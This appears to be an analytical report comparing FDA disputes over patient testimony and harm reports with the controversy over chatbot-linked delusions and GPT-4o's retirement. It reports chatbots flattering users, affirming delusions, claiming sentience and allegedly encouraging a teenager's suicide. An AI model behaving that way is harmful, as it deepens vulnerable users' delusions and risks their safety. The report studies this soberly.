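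Jeffrey Roberts, who coordinated the Lotronex Action Group, presented the group's own survey of 485 current and former users in *FDA Advisory Committee for Lotronex* (2002). He reported that 59% had no side effects, 25% had constipation and 1% had ischemic colitis, and concluded that patients were prepared to accept the risks. But 1% is a high rate for an injury that can require surgery. The company estimated the rate at one in 700. FDA's epidemiologists estimated one in 182 over 24 weeks, based on a trial with ten cases among 1,819 women on the drug and none among 899 on other treatment. The survey's 1% was about five self-selected people, so it cannot establish the true rate, but it gave no reason to think the risk was small.

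The main dispute was whether patients could stop taking the drug in time. The company proposed to teach them to recognize warning signs. FDA scientists had written in 2000 that early warning was "clearly not feasible", because the drug's injuries could begin with the same abdominal pain as the illness.

#### The terms of the drug's return

In June 2002, the FDA allowed alosetron back on the market for women with severe disease who had not responded to conventional treatment (FDA, 2002). The starting dose was half the original one. Doctors had to enroll in a prescribing program, patients had to sign a form acknowledging the risks, and pharmacists could fill only prescriptions with a special sticker. BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002) reports that it was the first drug the FDA had allowed back after a safety withdrawal, and that an FDA official attributed the decision to strong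 patient demand.

The terms also excluded some people who had asked for the drug. AccessWDUN's *FDA panel considers patients' pleas to bring back risky bowel drug* (2002) reported that Corey Miller, an Atlanta architect, had stockpiled the drug and called it his miracle. He could not qualify because trials had not shown that it worked in men.

Critics thought the restrictions were too loose. The advisory committee had wanted a national registry of patients, but FDA did not require one, and doctors could certify their own competence. Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen had proposed a monitored research program limited to people who had already used alosetron without complications. This would have let existing users keep the drug without exposing new patients to it, and FDA had made similar arrangements for two other withdrawn drugs. In *Alosetron* (Moynihan, 2002), senior members of the committee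 warned of more deaths.

#### What happened afterward

Wolfe predicted that FDA would have to ban alosetron again, which it has not done, but the restrictions did not work as smoothly as planned. By 2004, 20% of patients did not meet all the criteria and 20% of prescribing doctors had not enrolled, according to *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* (Wolfe, 2004). A routine follow-up survey of patients uncovered 11 of the first 16 cases of colitis or serious constipation. Prescribing doctors reported none of the eight serious constipation cases, even though enrolled doctors had promised to report them.

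*A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety* (Tong, Nicandro and colleagues, 2013) found 29 probable or possible cases of ischemic colitis between 2002 and 2011, about one per 1,000 patient-years. FDA's epidemiologists had earlier estimated 17 per 1,000. Lower doses and better patient selection may explain part of the difference. Underreporting may also contribute, because the lower figure counts cases reported to the company's safety database, while the higher one comes from a trial in which investigators looked for them. The company's study had no comparison group to separate these explanations.

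The evidence of benefit grew stronger when *Randomised clinical trial*, a later study of women with severe disease, found that alosetron improved their quality of life and reduced restrictions on their daily activities. These patients had made the most desperate pleas, and the trial results matched their testimony. In 2023 FDA ended the special program, though it kept its strongest warning on the label. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* cites stable injury reports and an analysis of new users from 2016 to 2020, which found colitis at the rate already given in the label.

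Most former users never went back to the drug. About 317,000 people had received prescriptions before its return, but only 29,000 received them between November 2002 and June 2008, according to *Treatment related risk, benefit, and access in functional GI and motility disorders* (2012), a report by the patient foundation IFFGD. The foundation blames doctors' reluctance to enroll and patients' fear. The drug's later seller paid to print the report.

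The foundation's 2007 survey of 1,966 patients also suggests that campaigners spoke for only some patients. When asked about a drug that FDA had removed over a possible but unproven risk, 48% wanted it kept off the market until the risk was confirmed or ruled out, and 19% wanted it back. The respondents were also volunteers, answering a hypothetical question, but they were a broader group than people who had organized to bring back one drug.

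Alosetron's return supports restricted access as an alternative to a ban, although the restrictions relied on doctors who could judge severity and pharmacists who could refuse to sell the drug. An AI developer that wanted to restrict a model in the same way would need substitutes for both.

### Approvals before the evidence was settled

In 2008 FDA gave bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer after a trial in which it lengthened the time before the cancer grew from about six months to almost twelve, without clearly extending life. Two further trials found a delay of only about one to three months. At a hearing in June 2011, women who had lived for years on the drug begged FDA not to take the approval away. The committee voted unanimously against them, and FDA revoked the breast-cancer approval that November.

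Later evidence supported FDA. In a pooled analysis of three trials with more than 2,400 patients, median survival was about 27 months with or without bevacizumab. Some of the women may have responded unusually well, but no test could identify such patients in advance or show that they would have died sooner on chemotherapy alone. Patients who are doing well on a drug may take its provisional approval as final. Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, use the case to argue that the public may not understand or accept the withdrawal of a conditional approval.

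Eteplirsen had the opposite outcome. It treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease caused by a lack of the protein dystrophin. Its maker, Sarepta, relied mainly on a study of 12 boys that had a placebo group for only 24 weeks and then compared the treated boys with records of untreated patients. About fifty people spoke at the hearing in April 2016, many of them parents who said their sons could still walk or feed themselves because of the drug. The committee narrowly voted that the dystrophin evidence was inadequate.

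Woodcock, who still headed the drug center, overruled her reviewers, and FDA granted accelerated approval in September. In the boys whose biopsies supported the decision, dystrophin had risen on average from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. FDA asked for a confirmatory trial by 2021, but that deadline passed without one. European regulators refused to authorize the drug in 2018. The parents knew better than anyone what their sons could do, but because the disease progresses at different speeds in different boys, they could not know how their sons would have fared untreated.

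AMX0035 had a better trial. Amylyx tested the drug in 137 people with ALS, a disease that paralyzes and usually kills within a few years, and found somewhat slower decline over 24 weeks. The ALS Association, which campaigned for approval, had helped to fund the trial. In March 2022 an advisory committee voted 6 to 4 that the evidence was not enough. FDA reconvened the committee in September, an unusual step. Patients again asked for access while a larger trial continued, and an Amylyx executive promised to withdraw the drug if that trial failed. The committee voted 7 to 2 in favor, and FDA approved the drug that month.

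The larger trial, with 664 participants, found no benefit in 2024, so patients had spent time and money on a drug that apparently did not work. FDA had not made withdrawal a condition of approval, but Amylyx kept its executive's promise and took the drug off the market within weeks, far faster than bevacizumab lost its breast-cancer approval.

#### The dispute over Elevidys

Testimony about the benefits of Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy, also for Duchenne, conflicted with reports of deaths. FDA approved it for four- and five-year-olds in 2023. A placebo-controlled trial of 125 boys then missed its main goal. The treated boys scored only 0.65 points better on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2024 Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, went against his reviewers' advice and extended the approval to older patients, including those who could not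 walk.

In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne. On 18 July FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company at first refused, then agreed. Families and advocacy groups pleaded for access, because boys with Duchenne lose muscle they cannot regain. On 28 July FDA allowed shipments to resume for boys who could walk. Pressure was not the only possible reason for this decision, because FDA had by then concluded that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. Prasad, who had studied paid speakers at cancer hearings, was running the FDA center responsible for the treatment. He left the agency on 29 July amid political criticism and returned within two weeks.

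In November 2025 FDA limited the approved use to patients who could walk and added its strongest type of warning, for liver failure. As with alosetron, it kept the drug available to the group for which it judged the balance of benefit and risk more favorable. But the failed trial had left the benefit uncertain even for that group.

### Flibanserin and the argument from fairness

FDA had twice declined to approve flibanserin, a pill for low sexual desire in premenopausal women, when the Even the Score campaign began in 2014. Sprout Pharmaceuticals, which owned the drug, helped fund the campaign. Campaigners said FDA was holding women to a stricter standard than men, who already had several drugs for sexual problems. FDA rejected the charge, pointing out that the best-known of those drugs treated erections, not desire.

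In trials, women taking flibanserin had about 0.5 to 1 more satisfying sexual events a month than women on placebo. The drug could also cause sleepiness, low blood pressure and fainting, especially with alcohol. At the June 2015 hearing, women described how losing desire had damaged their marriages. The committee voted 18 to 6 for approval with measures to control the risks, and FDA approved the drug in August. In a later pooled analysis of eight trials, the benefit was about 0.5 extra events a month.

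The women's distress was evidence of an unmet need, but neither it nor the comparison with men made the drug more effective. A modest benefit may still be worth having, and women who know its size and the risks should decide whether it is.

### Rescue and harm in the same trials

MDMA-assisted therapy is the closest of these cases to GPT-4o in that participants in the same research program testified both to being rescued and to being harmed. Lykos Therapeutics combined MDMA, or ecstasy, with long psychotherapy sessions to treat post-traumatic stress disorder. In its second large trial, 71% of the MDMA group no longer met the criteria for the disorder at the end, compared with 48% of those given the same therapy with a placebo.

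Those numbers were hard to interpret because about 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group correctly guessed which they had received. People who knew they had taken MDMA may have expected to improve, and disappointment may have affected those who knew they had not, which could widen the gap between the groups' reports even if the drug had no other effect.

At the hearing in June 2024, some people said the treatment had given them back their lives. Critics described participants who became suicidal and therapists who crossed physical or sexual boundaries. One incident was also captured on video from an earlier trial, which showed therapists holding down and cuddling a distressed participant. Groups that wanted psychedelic treatments approved organized the testimony on one side, and opponents of the company organized it on the other.

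The committee voted 9 to 2 that Lykos had not shown the treatment to be effective and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA declined to approve it in August and asked for another large trial. Reviewers had found that the company failed to record effects such as euphoria, which mattered for judging the risk of abuse. Days after the decision, the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers on earlier MDMA research because of unethical conduct at a trial site.

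Testimony about harm was useful here because it named people and events that investigators could check. It could not show how common misconduct was or whether MDMA worked. The grateful participants may also have been right about their own recovery, but so many people could tell who had received MDMA that the trial could not show how much of that recovery came from the drug.

### What pressure changed and whether testimony predicted benefit

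In these cases, pressure mostly affected how much uncertainty FDA would tolerate and on what terms patients could get a drug. AIDS activists won earlier access and better trials. The alosetron campaign helped replace a complete withdrawal with restrictions, and the ALS campaign helped get a drug approved about 17 months before its decisive trial reported results. Pressure had less effect when the committee was nearly unanimous, as with bevacizumab and MDMA. The effect of pressure is difficult to isolate because campaigns coincided with company lobbying, new data and the views of powerful officials such as Woodcock, who favored access in both the alosetron and eteplirsen disputes.

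Testimony was a poor guide to whether a drug worked. Patients spoke with much the same conviction for alosetron, which later helped women with severe disease in a trial, and for AMX0035, which failed. A committee could not have told which drug worked from the speakers' sincerity or number.

Patients' statements about what they would accept were more useful. In the alosetron group's second survey, 96% said they would sign a consent form, and the FDA required a signed form when it allowed the drug back on the market.

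## What can reports of harm establish?

Because drug trials can miss rare or delayed harms, regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. Much of it comes from spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected harm from doctors, patients and companies. These reports can expose a new danger quickly but are much worse at showing how common it is. The accounts people have gathered of delusion and suicide involving chatbots have the same strength and weakness.

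### How regulators judge a single case

Modern systems for reporting drug reactions grew out of the thalidomide disaster. In December 1961 the Lancet published a letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, who had seen severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers took the drug in pregnancy. He put the usual rate of birth defects at about 1.5%. Britain started its Yellow Card reporting scheme in 1964, and other countries built similar systems. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, a person making the report, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, without proof that the drug caused the reaction.

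An assessor then looks at how the case unfolded. Suppose a patient gets a rash two days after starting an antibiotic. The rash fades within a week of stopping the drug, which assessors call a positive dechallenge. Months later another doctor prescribes the same antibiotic and the rash returns within hours, a positive rechallenge. If the patient was taking nothing else and had no infection that causes rashes, the antibiotic almost certainly caused the rash.

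Most cases are less clear. The World Health Organization's scale runs from "certain" to "unlikely", and a case usually counts as only "possible" if the timing fits but an illness or another drug could also explain what happened. The method also works badly for some of the worst harms. When a person has died, nobody can observe whether they would have recovered after stopping the drug, and in an illness that comes and goes, recovery after stopping may be a coincidence.

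### Screening thousands of reports

Regulators receive too many reports to study each one closely, so they use statistics to find unusual patterns. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction by the same share for other drugs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Liver injury | All other reactions | Total reports |
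|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = (40 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 4% ÷ 1% = 4

One widely used rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more cases, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, conditions that drug X would meet.

But the calculation leaves out how many people took each drug, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that drug X makes liver injury four times as likely. If drug X caused fewer headaches and rashes than its competitors, liver injury would make up a larger share of its reports without being any more common.

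Publicity can distort the ratio too. If a television program about drug X prompted 60 more people to report liver injuries, the ratio would rise from 4 to about 9.4, even though the drug had not changed.

### Missing reports and extra ones

A 2006 review of 37 studies found that reporting systems typically missed about 94% of drug side effects. At that rate, ten reports would represent more than 160 cases, but regulators can't rely on that ratio because the missing share varies greatly between drugs and over time.

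Lawsuits can inflate the number of reports. Between 2003 and 2011, the FDA received about 2,200 reports linking isotretinoin, an acne drug, to inflammatory bowel disease. Lawyers submitted 88% of them, compared with about 4% of reports for all drugs. The patients may well have had the disease and taken the drug, but the number of reports mainly reflected how many clients the lawyers had found. Later comparative studies mostly found no increase in risk.

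### The families who testified about antidepressants

In February 2004, the FDA's advisers held a hearing on antidepressants for children. Parents described children who had become agitated and killed themselves within days or weeks of starting the drugs. Other speakers said antidepressants had saved their lives or their children's. The timing of the deaths could not show whether the drugs had caused them, because depression itself can lead to suicide and people often start treatment when they are at their worst.

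British regulators had already warned doctors in 2003 not to give one of the drugs, paroxetine, to depressed patients under 18. At the FDA, the epidemiologist Andrew Mosholder had reviewed the companies' trials and concluded that antidepressants increased suicidal behavior in children. His superiors did not let him present that conclusion at the hearing. They doubted the companies had classified the events consistently. For example, one company had recorded a suicide attempt when a girl slapped herself in the face.

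The FDA asked specialists organized by Columbia University to classify the events again without knowing which patients had taken the drug. Its staff then pooled 24 randomized controlled trials with about 4,600 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on placebo. In September the advisers voted 15 to 8 for the FDA's strongest warning, and the agency ordered it in October.

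The reanalysis partly supported the families' suspicion. Of every 100 young people on the drugs, about four became suicidal, and about two of those four would have done so on placebo. So parents who blamed the drug for a child's suicidal behavior had only about an even chance of being right about that child, even after researchers had established the effect. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, so the reanalysis could not measure the effect on deaths.

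The hearing added to the pressure on FDA to do the reanalysis properly. But FDA answered the question with data from trials the companies had already run.

### The patients whom British doctors dismissed

Britain's Cumberlege review shows what can happen when officials and doctors disregard reports of harm. Julia Cumberlege, a former health minister, spent two years investigating three treatments and heard from more than 700 affected people. Her July 2020 report, *First Do No Harm*, described a slow and defensive health system in which doctors had for years dismissed women's symptoms as normal or imaginary.

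Surgeons used pelvic mesh, a plastic net, to treat incontinence and prolapse. Some women developed constant pain, and some could no longer walk properly or have sex. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can harm a fetus. About one in ten exposed babies has a physical malformation, and 30% to 40% have developmental problems. Yet many women learned of the danger only after having affected children. Primodos was a hormone tablet that British doctors used as a pregnancy test until the 1970s, and families believe it caused miscarriages and birth defects.

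The evidence of causation differed greatly among the three. Comparative studies had established valproate's effects. Surgeons could often see where mesh had cut into a patient's tissue, but the health service had kept no register and could not say how many women the mesh had injured. The causal link for Primodos remains disputed, and a government expert group concluded in 2017 that the evidence did not support one.

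Cumberlege did not settle that dispute, but she concluded that Primodos should have come off the market in 1967, when a study first suggested a risk. Other pregnancy tests were available, so women would have lost almost nothing.

The mesh case also shows why a small number of reports should not be reassuring. If a surgeon tells a woman that her pain has nothing to do with the operation, her case is unlikely to appear in a database of complications.

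### The Human Line Project's reports

The Human Line Project has the largest collection of reports about chatbots and delusion, which had grown from about 300 cases to 350 by March 2026, according to Futurism.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, examined accounts that people sent through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. They discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail from the original 237, leaving 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. A pair of raters with clinical experience coded each account.

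The raters found a clear description of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, or 55%. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had affirmed the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people had gone into hospital, and relatives or friends reported four suicides. The raters agreed only moderately about who was delusional, which is unsurprising because they had only short written accounts and could not examine anyone.

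Relatives reported isolation in 84% of cases, while users reported it in 31%. Relatives also reported loss of insight far more often, meaning that the person could not recognize the beliefs as delusions. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who have lost insight are less able to report it, or that relatives write in about the worst cases. The form may also have contributed to the difference in reported isolation, because it asked relatives directly whether the person had withdrawn from others.

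Most of the 86 accounts that give a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. The timing fits the theory that these changes caused harm. But the number of users was also growing, and the form only opened on 7 August, so people were most likely to report recent harm.

Morrin and colleagues present the accounts as a signal that needs investigation and make no claim about prevalence or cause. The study has ties to both sides, since one author, Etienne Brisson, founded the Human Line Project and two others receive OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

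### Most of the cases involved GPT-4o, but compared with what?

The Human Line Project asks relatives on its form which platform the person used but not which model, so it must have some other basis for saying that most of its cases involve GPT-4o. Morrin and colleagues report only that 68% of the accounts concern ChatGPT, and they note that this may simply reflect ChatGPT's share of the market.

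Even if every record correctly identified the model involved, we could infer little about a model's risk from its share of cases without knowing its share of conversations. Suppose GPT-4o handled 85% of all chatbot conversations in the period. If it were as risky per conversation as every other model, we would still expect it to account for 85% of the cases, or 255 out of 300.

The next table uses the same 255 invented cases and varies only GPT-4o's share of conversations. The last column shows GPT-4o's cases per conversation divided by the figure for all other models.

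| GPT-4o's share of conversations | Cases expected at equal risk | GPT-4o's relative risk if it had 255 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 3.8 |
| 85% | 255 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 285 | 0.3 |

So the same 255 cases could mean that GPT-4o was nearly four times as risky as its competitors or less than a third as risky. Hours of personal conversation would also be a better denominator than all conversations, because a request to fix a spreadsheet exposes a user to little danger of delusion. Even then, if lonely or unwell people preferred GPT-4o for its warmth, it would have more cases per hour even if it did nothing to cause them.

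A relative risk of 1 would not show that GPT-4o was safe, since all the models might be causing delusions at the same rate. To find that out, investigators would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Roughly 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so among 100 million users (a round number for illustration), about 27,000 would develop one even if chatbots had no effect. Coincidence could easily account for 300 reports, but 300 reports could also be a small fraction of the cases that chatbots caused.

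The Human Line Project's data cannot be used to calculate a proportional reporting ratio either. That would require a database that also records other complaints about each model, and the group collects only accounts of serious harm.

### What doctors found in individual patients

Clinical reports are usually more informative than web forms, because a doctor has examined the patient and looked for other causes. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through GPT-4o. In her chat logs, the model first warned her that it could not replace her brother, but later told her, "You're not crazy."

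The timing fits, since the belief took hold during a sleepless night of chatting and she entered hospital hours later. The delusions disappeared within about a week. But the hospital had also given her antipsychotics and stopped her stimulant medication, so it is unclear how much ending the chats contributed to her recovery.

Three months later the delusions came back. She was using ChatGPT heavily again, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while traveling. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate, and the second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the first delusions form, but they acknowledge that its role might have been coincidental. On the World Health Organization's scale, the case would probably count as "possible".

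Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, reports a case with fewer competing explanations. A student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks. He came to believe he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time. The case is stronger evidence, though mania often first appears at about that age and the heavy use may have been an early symptom.

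Other cases have an obvious competing cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice during a drug-induced episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at the hospital with a fever, cold symptoms and total insomnia.

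One recent case series gives the size of the population its cases came from. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened through chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 cases and to set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode, so people in the early stages of illness may be especially vulnerable.

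The figure of one in 7,700 is still not a risk per user. It leaves out people who never sought care, and patients whose doctors did not ask about chatbots or write down the answer. Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release, but this does not show that the model was responsible, because that period made up about 23 of the study's 40 months and chatbot use grew enormously during it. The records named ChatGPT in only 15 cases. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

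### The lawsuits as evidence

The San Francisco proceeding against OpenAI has grown from about a dozen lawsuits to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman, who is overseeing the cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products.

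That growth does not show that ChatGPT became more dangerous, because the number of suits, as with isotretinoin, depends partly on how many people hear about the litigation and find a lawyer. Lawyers also choose cases they think they can win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight early suits from the plaintiffs' own motion, and five of them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. That proportion reflects which cases lawyers took, so it does not show what usually happens to users.

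A complaint is also one side's account. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old son to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. These facts, if true, do not rule out the parents' claim. A chatbot could recommend a helpline many times and still make matters worse in other messages, and those messages may most affect people who are already at risk.

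The most recent death in the proceeding is that of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026, aged 15. The suit says he first expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, more than a month after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from it. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If ChatGPT did contribute to his death, removing GPT-4o did not eliminate the danger.

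Litigation can produce better evidence than a campaign can, because courts can force a company to hand over documents and witnesses have to answer questions from the other side. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the plaintiffs will seek OpenAI's internal safety tests and records of known risks. Bernard and Hendrix explain, however, that the eight state attorneys general mainly claim that OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety. The states could win on that claim without anyone learning how often ChatGPT causes delusions.

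### What could still support causation

Chat logs are better evidence than most drug-safety investigators get. A complete log with timestamps and model versions can show whether a delusion appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's, how many hours the person spent chatting, and what happened after the model changed. Investigators need the whole log, since a family or a company could choose misleading excerpts. They also need medical records, because sleep loss, drugs and earlier symptoms may not appear in the conversation.

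*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. These figures describe what happened in severe cases, but they cannot show what set those cases apart, because the study did not include heavy users who stayed well.

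Developers can also use logs to rerun part of a conversation with a different model. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly poorly in long conversations, while a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Simulations like these show how the models behave, and their results don't depend on who chose to report harm. But they don't show how a real person would have responded.

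OpenAI is best placed to go further because it knows how many people used each model and when. If signs of delusion in conversations rose among users who received the flattering update and fell after OpenAI withdrew it days later, while other users showed no such change, that would be strong evidence that the model's behavior mattered. The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 offers a similar test, but the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied stop eleven days before it.

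### Where people can report harm from AI

No regulator runs an equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme for chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis should be a separate diagnosis, proposes adapting the scheme to cover mental health harms from AI. People who want to report such harm now mostly go to the company, a support group, a journalist or a lawyer.

The nearest official channel is in the European Union. Under a 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, developers of the most capable models agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including deaths and serious harm to mental health. The developer files these reports, so they will not include cases it never hears about or does not connect to its model.

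The OECD runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect more harm, but journalists had also become much more interested in the subject.

The monitor can also present an allegation as fact. The summary in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* says that lawsuits allege GPT-4o contributed to suicides. Below it, an AI-written explanation that does not represent the OECD's official view states that the model's responses "directly contributed to these harms."

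A better system would borrow the basic design of drug side-effect reporting. It would accept reports from anyone and record the model version and the hours of use. Investigators would ask the person for permission to obtain the full log, then follow up to learn whether they recovered after stopping. Developers would supply usage figures so that investigators could calculate rates of reported harm.

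### When a harm report deserves more weight than a benefit report

Suppose one user says a chatbot prevented a suicide, and a mother says it caused another. Neither account shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Yet a regulator would normally open an investigation because of the mother's report, and would not approve a treatment because of the user's.

The main reason is that an investigation takes staff time and leaves the product available, while a mistaken approval exposes many people to something that may not work. A credible report of benefit can also justify an investigation, and researchers often start trials because a few patients improved unexpectedly. But regulators depend on individual reports more for rare harms than for benefits, because trials often miss rare harms.

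Some harms are also easier to attribute to a cause because they rarely occur without it. Thalidomide caused limb defects that were otherwise so rare that a modest number of cases was alarming. Recovery from depression is harder to attribute to a treatment, because depression often lifts without one. Harm from chatbots is also hard to identify this way, because delusions and suicides were common long before chatbots existed.

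This asymmetry is fair only when it is used to justify an investigation. A company that withdraws a product because of harm reports alone makes a decision as consequential as an approval, and the users who lose the product can reasonably ask for comparable evidence. Even a warning can do damage. After the FDA's antidepressant warning, doctors diagnosed and treated depression in fewer young people, and some studies link the warning to more suicides, though researchers dispute that.

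Acting on suspicion of harm is easier to defend when users would lose little. Primodos had safe substitutes, so a plausible risk was reason enough to remove it. Valproate is a harder case because no other drug works as well for some people with epilepsy, so British regulators restricted its use in women who could become pregnant. GPT-4o's supporters say it was irreplaceable for them. If they are right, OpenAI needed stronger evidence of harm to justify removing it than it would have needed for a model users could easily replace.

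A temporary restriction can be reasonable while the evidence is incomplete, but only if someone uses the time to investigate whether the suspicion is correct. OpenAI has the logs and usage figures to begin that work. Neither the bereaved families nor the users who want GPT-4o back can do it themselves.

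## What can testimonials and community surveys establish about benefit?

Supporters of GPT-4o have tried to document its benefits through tens of thousands of posts and a survey, run by two supporters, that asked how much respondents' lives had improved. This material is good evidence of how people used the model but weak evidence of how much it helped them.

### What campaigners write

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around GPT-4o's first removal. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and about 13% expressed practical dependence. One user wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression", and another wrote of losing a partner in a creative business.

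The two categories overlap. Lai's codebook counts feeling valued and understood as practical dependence. Only 55 posts, fewer than 4%, mentioned productivity or automating tasks, so much of the 13% may be emotional too.

These percentages are also shares of posts rather than people. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. One account posted 79 times, while more than half of the accounts posted once. Lai adds that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

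Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The table groups those 22,879 posts by reason, and a post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
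| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public interest, accessibility or ethics | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

Some of these reasons do not describe a benefit. A user can believe that OpenAI treated its customers unfairly without having gained much from GPT-4o. Lai found that 28% of posts that complained about losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Some of the protest was about how OpenAI removed the model, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how many people the model had helped.

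Wu's shares are approximate. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, for the coding. In a check of 200 posts, five models and one human researcher agreed reasonably well on the main categories of reasons but less well on combinations of them. Wu had not yet finished the same checks for the other parts of the analysis.

The choice of posts also makes a large difference. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the removal and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, though the Japanese and English posters may have differed in other ways. Either way, a developer who read posts in only one language would get a misleading picture of the reaction.

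None of these studies can estimate what share of all GPT-4o users felt attached to it or benefited from it. All three drew on people who chose to post, and Lai and Wu searched only for the campaign's own hashtag.

### A survey by two campaigners

Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, tried to quantify the benefit. They disclosed at the start of their report that they both belong to the #keep4o movement and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. They wrote the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. They published their questions and analysis code, asked readers to check the work for bias, and listed many of its weaknesses.

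A survey advertised in December 2025 under the #keep4o hashtag and on a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT had 645 respondents after people who failed simple checks were removed. Current users looked back and rated their functioning and wellbeing from 1 to 10, both before they used GPT-4o and while they had stable access to it, which ended on 7 August 2025. Those with a disability, illness or mental health condition reported an average gain of 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 for those without.

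Users with conditions reported lower starting scores, which could partly explain the difference between the groups. Someone who starts at 3 on this scale can gain seven points, but someone who starts at 8 can gain only two.

A larger problem is that respondents gave both scores from memory. By December they were looking back at least four months, and those who had used GPT-4o since its release were looking back more than a year and a half. Many were also angry, and 89% of current users said OpenAI's public statements had undermined their trust in the company. People who believe a company took something precious from them may remember their lives as worse before they had it, and better while they had it, than they would have said at the time.

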